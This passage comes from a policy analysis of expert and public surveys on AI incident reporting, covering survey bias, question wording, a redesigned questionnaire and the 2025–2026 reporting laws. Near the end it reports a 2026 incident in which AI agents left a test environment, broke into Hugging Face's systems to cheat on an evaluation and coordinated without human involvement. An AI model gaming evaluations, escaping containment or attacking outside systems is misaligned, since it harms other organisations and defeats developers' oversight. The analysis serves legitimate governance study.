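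The paper also reports a *U* of 1,106,715 for labs against civil society, but *U* cannot be larger than the number of pairs of ratings, one from each group. Twenty-five lab employees could supply at most 25 × 50 = 1,250 ratings and 13 people from civil society at most 650, which makes at most 812,500 pairs. The paper's appendix does not explain the figure, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the sector data. It may be a simple slip in reporting, but it is another reason to doubt that lab employees agreed more than people from civil society.

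### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Other researchers have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI specialists. They mostly asked for forecasts or general attitudes, so their results can't confirm the 98% support for monitoring. But they had more resources to study who answers such surveys, and three of the teams did so.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, which took place in 2016 and had a 21% response rate among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey team kept the questionnaire short and did not mention its content in the invitation, so that people with strong views would have less reason to seek it out. They then compared the backgrounds of 406 respondents with those of 399 randomly chosen people who had not responded. This allowed them to rule out a large bias from the characteristics they measured,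 but not from any others.

In 2019 a team that included Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, who later worked on the 2023 governance survey, contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 524 responses, or 20%. A companion paper on the same survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives 17% because it divides the same 524 by 3,030 people contacted. The forecasts come from only 296 people, since most of the other respondents skipped the forecasting questions, so neither rate applies to them. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia and had fewer citations, but Zhang and colleagues did not consider the bias worrying.

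In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. In a pilot, the researchers offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents and found that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women were 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

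The 2019 survey and Uuk and colleagues' 2024 survey also included few industry staff. The 2023 governance survey recruited unusually many, which partly makes up for its small sample.

How much a shortage of industry staff distorts a result depends on the question. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researchers in industry and academia both put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5%, so adding more industry staff would barely have changed that figure. In the 2023 governance survey, lab staff and academics were 0.9 points apart on a five-point scale on notifying a government before deployment, so the mix of employers matters a great deal for that question.

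#### The expert who read the questions and declined

Comparisons of this kind cannot identify people who decline to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

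A table of demographics would count Dietterich as a senior, much-cited academic who did not respond, but it would not show that he had rejected the survey's premise. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. His answers count in the results, although he thinks the questions encouraged baseless speculation.

A third researcher, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, also did not take part. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores strangers who email her to ask for more work, and guessed that the people who do answer are more junior. The low response among highly cited researchers in the 2019 and 2023 surveys fits her guess.

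Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few can have left in protest after starting. Her best argument is that the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable AI. A high response rate among AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the result.

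That argument covers people who were too keen to answer, but not people like Dietterich. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents decline because of their opinions, and she thinks the effect would be small. Her arithmetic is correct. Half of the respondents gave an answer of 5% or more. If a tenth of the nonrespondents declined because of their opinions and would all have answered less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%. But only 12 of the tens of thousands of people who did not respond to the 2024 survey told AI Impacts why, which is too few to rule out that half of the nonrespondents declined because of their opinions. That seems very unlikely, but it would lower the share to 29%.

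The Dietterich case is relevant to governance surveys because someone who thinks "AGI labs" is a misleading category, or that companies should face laws rather than lists of good practices, has a reason to close a questionnaire full of statements about what AGI labs should do.

#### More than 4,000 answers

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint website, and paid nobody to answer. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The analysed responses come from 4.3% of those invited.

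O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results, but they report no comparison with nonrespondents. AI Impacts criticises them for this omission, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. Both criticisms seem fair.

Worst-case limits make plain how little the number of answers helps with nonresponse. The distance between the lowest and the highest possible result is always the share of people who did not answer, however many did:

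| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Distance between worst-case limits | Comparison with nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | 55% | 45 points | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | 80 points | Yes |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 2,778 | 15% | 85 points | Yes |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4.3% | 96 points | None reported |

For example, 3.4% of those who answered an open question in the London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. Among everyone invited, the share could in principle be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. The smallest survey in the table has the narrowest range, but that range applies only to the 92 people on its list.

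### A large sample from the wrong list

A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a list that misrepresents the population. If opinion is evenly split, a random sample of 51 people has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and one of 4,260 people has a standard error of 0.8. But if the larger sample comes from a list on which support is ten points higher than in the population of interest, its typical error (the square root of the variance plus the squared bias) is √(0.8² + 10²), or about 10 points. A random sample of 51 people from the population of interest would give a better estimate.

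Whether a list of experts is the wrong one to survey depends on the question. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, which suits a study of what a broad research community worries about. Two thirds of their respondents agreed that AI creators should be held responsible for their systems' real-world effects. But few of those respondents probably had reason to consider whether a near miss in a company's testing environment should be reported to a regulator within a day or a month, so even a precise estimate of their views on that point would mostly measure first impressions.

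In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its list from two publication venues to six. Where the researchers checked, authors from the original two gave answers very similar to the full sample's, which is good evidence that this particular change hardly mattered. However, Mitchell pointed out that the six venues still left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and comparing groups of machine-learning authors can't show how ethicists would have answered.

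When a survey covers groups with different views, its overall result can depend on how many respondents come from each group. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most of those contacted were authors at a machine-learning conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and the overall mean was 3.13, slightly on the side of "overstated". With equal numbers of safety researchers and academics, the same group averages would have produced an overall mean of 2.42, clearly on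 the other side.

Researchers can also lose track of how many people had the chance to answer, and then they can't calculate a response rate or the worst-case limits. This may have happened with *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities for AI reliability and security and had 53 respondents. The invitations were meant to reach roughly equal numbers of specialists in each area, but the responses were uneven. One possible explanation the paper gives is that recipients forwarded the survey to people who had not been formally recruited. The paper asks readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

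The list of 92 has the opposite fault. It was narrow, though the researchers knew exactly whom they had asked. Doubling the sample by asking those 92 to recommend colleagues would have made it look more impressive, but the answers would probably have been very similar. Asking twenty accident investigators, product-safety lawyers and sceptics of AGI would have shown more about how far the agreement extends.

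## How question wording and answer scales shape measured support

The results of the 2023 survey would depend on its wording even if every expert in the field had answered. Forty-nine of the 51 people Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that labs should tell "appropriate state actors" and each other about accidents and near misses. Most of them no doubt favour some kind of incident reporting, but several features of the original statement and its answer scale also make agreement likely.

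### Agreeing out of habit

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Researchers can look for it by asking some people whether they agree with a statement and asking others to choose between that statement and a rival one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes such an experiment with the American public. In the agree/disagree version, 55% agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. Among those asked to choose between military strength and diplomacy as the best way, 33% chose military strength and 55% chose diplomacy.

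That 22-point drop has two possible causes, because the second version also reminded people of diplomacy. Researchers can isolate acquiescence by comparing responses to opposite statements. In 2020, Hill and Roberts randomly showed Americans either a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its negation. Without acquiescence, the share accepting the claim should equal the share rejecting the negation. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reanalysis and replication, reports a gap of about 15 points in the original data, 12 points in a 2025 repeat on the same online platform, and 5 points on a higher-quality panel.

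Experts may also be prone to acquiescence bias. Pew reports that less educated people acquiesce more, but in Hill and Roberts's corrected data, people who claimed postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. The replication traced this result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and education made no difference on the better panel. These questions were about political rumours, though, and people probably have firmer opinions about their own field.

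Methodologists disagree about how much the agree/disagree format lowers the quality of answers. In a randomised experiment, Saris, Revilla and colleagues found that agree/disagree questions produced much lower-quality answers than questions with options specific to the subject, such as "very important" to "not important". But *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that there is little evidence that rewriting questions in this way improves the data. The size of the bias towards agreeing also varies between samples and topics, according to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), so subtracting a standard amount would not reliably correct the 2023 results.

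Acquiescence alone can't explain the support for incident reporting. Subtracting as much as 22 points would still leave 74%, and only 42% of the same experts supported notifying other labs before deployment. But all 50 statements called for more caution, oversight or openness, so someone who habitually agrees would give the same answers as a committed supporter. A few statements in the opposite direction, such as "labs should keep near misses confidential", would have helped distinguish the two.

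### Looking responsible

People also shade their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. They understate their drug use and tax evasion and overstate how often they go to church. Pew Research Center notes that the bias can be stronger when an interviewer is present, so the anonymous online format of the 2023 survey should have reduced it. But people still want to think well of themselves when they answer anonymously, and few AI safety specialists would be comfortable disagreeing with a statement about reporting accidents.

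A list experiment can measure this bias. Half the respondents see four statements and say only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of respondents who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their own view. The method needs a large sample. With 25 people in each half and counts that have a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 55 percentage points.

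### Abstract wording and "appropriate"

An abstract statement lets each respondent imagine a version they like, so people who want different restrictions can all agree with it. In a fairly clear example from the 2023 survey, 42 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed that labs should put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models after deployment, and the mean was 1.80. Statements about particular ways to limit a release got less support. The mean was 1.33 for releasing models in stages and 1.19 for offering them only through an interface that the lab controls, although the latter statement was worded only as something labs should "strongly consider".

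The word "appropriate" makes it even harder to disagree. A respondent who thinks that sending reports to the police would be harmful can still agree, because they can consider the police an inappropriate recipient. Only someone who thinks that *no* state body should receive reports has a reason to object. But such qualifiers don't guarantee a high score, since "appropriate" also appears in the much less popular statements on registering large training runs and notifying governments before deployment. The word probably removes objections to the choice of recipient, but not to the duty itself.

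### No cost and no alternative

The reporting statement omits the downsides of reporting. Mentioning downsides can greatly change measured support. In a Pew survey from January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

The drawbacks of incident reporting might include lawsuits based on the reports, leaks of security weaknesses, and demands on staff time. A survey question that mentions only these drawbacks would bias answers against incident reporting, so a fair question also needs to mention the main benefit, such as letting other companies fix the same fault.

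The 2023 survey also gave respondents no alternative to compare the duty with. Some may have preferred reporting to silence but would have chosen voluntary exchanges between companies over reports to a government. They would have given the same answer as respondents who preferred reports to a government.

### Four duties in one statement

The statement combines four duties: reporting accidents to governments, accidents to rival labs, near misses to governments, and near misses to rival labs. Pew advises against such "double-barreled" questions because the answers are hard to interpret.

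If respondents read the sentence strictly and agreed only if they accepted all four duties, then at least 96% supported each one. But many people probably respond to the general idea. Someone who wants governments to hear about serious accidents might agree without giving much thought to whether Google DeepMind should tell OpenAI about every failed test. In that case, 96% could greatly overstate support for some of the duties. The survey can't show which reading was more common.

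The statement gives an AI incident database as an example of a reporting channel. Some of these databases are public, so a respondent could reasonably have taken the statement to mean that everybody would see the reports.

### Little room at the top of the scale

When most people choose the highest answer, a scale cannot separate what they like from what they consider essential. In 2023, the median answer was "strongly agree" for 33 of the 50 statements, excluding "I don't know" answers. A respondent who thought incident reporting was ten times as important as having a chief risk officer could not express that if they strongly agreed with both.

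Small differences near the top can also depend on one person's answer. Incident reporting had a mean of 1.72 (86 points across 50 people). If the one person who strongly disagreed had strongly agreed instead, the mean would have been 1.80 (90 points), and incident reporting would have risen from tenth place to fifth.

### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues expected criticism of their abstract wording, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that researchers should first find the general practices with broad support, and that others can then work out the details. They also wrote that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice were still open to debate.

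Asking about broadly worded practices first is reasonable, and low scores are informative. If experts dislike even a vague promise to notify rival labs, drafting a detailed rule is probably not worth the effort yet. But a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, so the answers did little to narrow the list.

The argument also assumes that experts will still support a measure once its details are specified. The 2024 survey on thresholds suggests that some support remains, since mean support for telling a government about particular breaches was positive but never above 1.26, compared with 1.72 for incident reporting in 2023. Different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so the gap isn't a direct measure of how much added detail reduces support.

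Agreement can shrink quickly when a rule has several parts. Suppose that everyone supports incident reporting in principle, and that 75% prefer the same option on each of five details: definition, recipient, deadline, publicity and penalty. If these preferences are independent of one another, the share who prefer the whole package is

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

Most people would accept a compromise on some details, so actual support for the package would be higher than 24%, but we can infer little about how much higher from 100% support for the principle. The abstract question is therefore useful for choosing which policies to develop, but the result is weak evidence of support for a particular law.

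### Asking people to choose

Several designs prevent respondents from supporting everything equally. In the simplest, respondents rank items or pick a limited number of them, as they did in the 2024 effectiveness survey. This can reveal a large gap between concern and priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 US registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. However, a ranking doesn't show how much more important one item is than the next.

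Budget allocation questions show roughly how strongly respondents prefer one measure to another. Respondents might divide 100 new staff at a regulator among testing models, inspecting companies and analysing incident reports. An expert who assigns 60 people to testing and 10 to incident reports has expressed a much clearer priority than one who strongly agrees with both. But the expert may think ten people are enough to analyse the reports, so a small allocation doesn't necessarily mean they consider the work unimportant.

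In a paired comparison, respondents see two measures at a time and choose one. Researchers can then estimate a strength *s* for each measure, using the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing A over B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If incident reporting has a strength of 3 and audits have a strength of 1, the model predicts that people will choose reporting over audits three times out of four. Each choice is easy, but the number of pairs grows fast. Ten measures make 45 pairs, and the 50 practices in the 2023 survey would make 1,225.

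In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages of features. The researcher randomly varies several of these features to separate each one's effect on people's choices from the effects of the others. This method suits incident reporting because a real law has to set the recipient, deadline and penalty together.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

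Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

The 12 points somewhat understate how people chose when safety and innovation were in direct competition. Both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, and in those pairs the aim couldn't affect the choice. Let *x* be the share who chose the safety proposal when the aims differed. Then

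0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56, so *x* ≈ 0.6.

About six in ten people chose safety over innovation when they had to pick one. That is a clear preference, but the majorities who agreed in the expert surveys were much larger.

The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, so experts may not make the same choices as the public.

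The preference for safety hardly depended on the order of the three topics, but the preference for government authority did. Compared with the first topic a person saw, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged only about 3 points overall, there must have been almost no preference for government authority in the first topic. Lundgren and Tallberg report these differences in their supplement, but they describe the preference in the main text without mentioning them.

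Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret this as broad support for regulation. The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices, because people who rate everything generously can push up every score. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people use scales. The choices avoid that problem, but both options were always some form of regulation, so a person who wanted none still had to choose one.

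### A poll by an advocacy group

The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The most prominent result in its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions, so readers can check how it may have affected the answers.

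The off-switch question was one of three bare agree/disagree statements, which drew 82% to 86% agreement. None mentioned a cost, and the off-switch statement didn't specify how the switch would work. Another statement combined a factual claim, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, with a demand that Congress address it. Eight other questions asked voters to support or oppose a policy after reading arguments from both sides, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. One of these, on protecting AI company employees who report safety risks to the government, got 69%. The two sets of questions cover different subjects, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

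In the institute's most lopsided result, 78% chose "regulatory guardrails" and 8% chose no regulation. The description of guardrails included preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control but no costs, and the description of no regulation included no benefits. The institute writes that it measured policy preferences mainly through forced choices, "with each option paired against its strongest objection", but this question didn't include those objections.

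The poll also shows that support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban new data centres in their community, but only 38% did when it was data centres with AI guardrails. The institute sensibly concludes that voters mainly object to the lack of rules. By the same reasoning, agreement that labs should report incidents may partly reflect opposition to labs telling nobody.

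The panel is another reason for caution. The institute recruited people through Cint, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found two to three times as much acquiescence on a Cint platform as on the better panel. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but the replication found that such checks don't fully solve the problem.

The institute is probably right that most of the public supports AI regulation, but 86% is a poor estimate of the size of that majority. In a nationally representative survey of 1,330 US adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

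### What 50 experts could support

Lundgren and Tallberg had more than 14,000 respondents, while a panel of AI governance experts may have 50. The table gives approximate limits for a panel of 50 at the usual 5% significance level. The limits in the last two rows are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated as if repeated answers from one person were independent.

| Design | What a panel of 50 could detect or estimate |
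|---|---|
| Two wordings, each shown to 25 people | A fall in agreement from 96% to 72%, but not to 76% |
| Both wordings shown to all 50 | Six people who accept one wording and reject the other, if nobody does the reverse |
| Ranking of five measures | A difference of about 0.6 places between two average ranks |
| Division of 100 staff among several tasks | Each average to within about 4 staff, if the standard deviation is 15 |
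| Paired comparison of ten measures, 15 pairs per person | How often people choose each measure, to within about 8 percentage points |
| Conjoint experiment, nine pairs per person | A preference of about 59% to 41% between two versions of a feature |

In the conjoint experiment, 50 people would judge 450 pairs, of which about 257 would differ on any given feature. The standard error is then 0.5 ÷ √257, or about 3.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a preference must be about 2.8 standard errors from an even split, which means that people choose the preferred option about 59% of the time. If answers by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, this threshold would rise to about 62%. A survey of 50 experts might therefore detect a preference as strong as the public's for safety, but detecting one as weak as the public's for international rules would require more than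 500 experts. Fifty would also be too few to show how features interact, such as whether experts accept heavier penalties when deadlines are longer.

Showing both wordings to everyone is the best use of a small panel. Some people will try to look consistent, so a randomly chosen half should see the abstract statement first and the other half the concrete one. Researchers can fully control random assignment, unlike random sampling, so even with a hand-picked panel they can validly test whether the wording changed the panelists' answers, though not whether it would change anyone else's.

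### A rewritten set of questions

The questions below replace the single statement used in 2023. They describe specific events instead of "accidents" and "near misses", and they name each recipient. The first is open-ended because a list suggests answers people might not think of themselves. In a Pew poll after the 2008 US election, 58% chose the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it without one.

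Every question after the first should include "I don't know" as an option, and half the panel should see the options in reverse order. The details of the rule in the last question are only examples. Researchers would compare the answers with each person's rating of the original statement, and count those who agree that labs should report incidents but reject this particular rule.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
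|---|---|---|
| Open question | What, if anything, should a frontier AI developer have to tell outsiders when something goes wrong? | Free text |
| Definition | For each event, should the developer have to report it to someone outside the company? (a) A model helps a user shut down a hospital's computers. (b) A model escapes from a test environment but does no damage. (c) A reviewer finds malicious code written by an AI agent before anyone runs it. | Required; voluntary; keep inside the company |
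| Recipient: government | Should the national AI regulator receive a full report of event (b)? Early warning could help it protect others, but a leak could expose the company's security weaknesses. | Yes, always; only if other companies face the same risk; no |
| Recipient: rivals | Should other frontier AI developers receive a full report of event (b)? They could fix the same fault, but they might also learn commercial secrets. | Yes, always; only if they face the same risk; no |
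| Deadline | If a report of event (a) is compulsory, when should the first version be due? Earlier reports allow a faster response but contain more mistakes. | 24 hours; 3 days; 15 days; 3 months; no fixed deadline |
| Publicity | What should the public eventually learn about event (b)? | The full report; a summary without security details; only yearly totals; nothing |
| Penalty | What is the heaviest penalty a regulator should be able to impose on a developer that deliberately hides event (a)? | None; public criticism; a fine; a ban on releasing new models |
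| Use in court | Should people suing the developer be able to use its report as evidence? This could help victims, but may make companies report less. | Yes; only if the company hid or falsified information; no |
| Priority | A regulator has 100 new staff. How many should work on testing models before release, inspecting companies, analysing incident reports, and helping victims? | Four numbers that add up to 100 |
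| Complete rule | Which would you choose for events (a) and (b)? | A legal duty to report to the regulator within 3 days, with fines for hiding an event and a public summary after 6 months; voluntary sharing between companies; no outside reporting |

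## Surveyed support compared with reporting rules and incidents since 2023

In 2023, 49 of 51 experts agreed that AI labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. At the time, neither the EU nor any US state legally required frontier AI developers to do so. As of December 2026, California and the EU have such laws in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The new rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents show which details missing from the 2023 statement mattered most.

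### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply, adds details such as deadlines.

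| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
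| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | No |
| Who is told | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

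Most of California's definition requires severe harm. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A "catastrophic risk" counts once it has led to harm, but the term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception is reportable even if nobody has been hurt, provided it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Other near misses are not reportable. For example, if an AI agent got into a hospital's network and staff disconnected it before any patient was harmed, its developer would not normally have to report the incident.

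In California, an incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so officials may learn about some dangers before an incident.

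New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Developers in New York must report whenever they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if they aren't certain, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The new office may share reports with other government bodies and will publish its own report every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

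The EU's code requires much more than California's form. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause. They must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

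The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. California's penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is never more than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's penalties were originally ten times higher, until legislators reduced them in the final version.

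### One duty out of four

The 2023 statement combined four duties. The laws in the table include only one of them in any general form, reporting accidents to governments, and they limit it to the most serious accidents. California's rule on deceptive models also covers a small part of a second duty, reporting near misses to governments.

None of these laws requires a company to tell its competitors about an incident. California's law lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list other developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

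The laws' narrowness does not contradict the survey, since legislators have to consider costs and industry opposition that the respondents could ignore. But the 96% support for "incident reporting" in 2023 was for a quite different policy from the one in SB 53, so the law does not fulfil it.

It is also doubtful whether the survey influenced California's law. SB 53's legislative findings cite hearing testimony and a report on frontier AI policy from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, but no expert survey. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gives the same origin. California's legislators did rely on experts, but the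 documented source is a report with reasons and recommendations. Survey respondents and legislators may have reached similar conclusions separately, for instance because both knew about accident reporting in aviation.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools, disclosed that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on its systems. The attacker carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. Days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

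Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the text of SB 53. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could plausibly have applied. Agents that leave a test environment to find the answers are arguably deceiving their developer, but officials would also have had to conclude that the deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.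 That is debatable, and the developer has to make the judgement first, when it decides whether to file a report.

In everyday English, one company's software breaking into another company's computers is an accident. Most of the experts who supported incident reporting in 2023 would probably have expected the duty to cover it. The survey's monitoring statement applies less clearly, because it concerned "deployed systems" and these models were running in a test.

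OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* why it is disputed whether the company had to. The breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so any earlier inquiry was presumably preliminary.

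Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. GovAI says such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons about safety, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules also do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, so other companies might repeat a mistake that OpenAI has already identified.

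The disagreements after the breach were about what counts as an incident, how much harm makes it reportable, and who should investigate, none of which the 2023 statement addressed.

#### Calls for a wider law

Wiener now considers the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho. In 2024 he sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Eight Californian members of Congress had written to Newsom about that bill and called its underlying concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. AI agents have since attacked outside systems by themselves.

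OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This reversal suggests that a single incident can change opinions about a reporting law. The 51 experts answered before any of these breaches, so it is hard to know whether they would now choose a narrow reporting duty or a broad one.

GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It proposes that governments test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

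Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader duty may burden both the companies and the authorities, especially if people have to read each report. But some events look trivial individually and serious only when there are many of them, and an authority that receives only the worst cases will miss such patterns. An intermediate option would be a short form for near misses and a full report for anything worse.

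The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach of the state laws, arguing that required transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and adds that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case makes that condition look essential, because the law can't produce such evidence if its threshold excludes the most informative incident of its first year.

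### Reporting deadlines and late discovery

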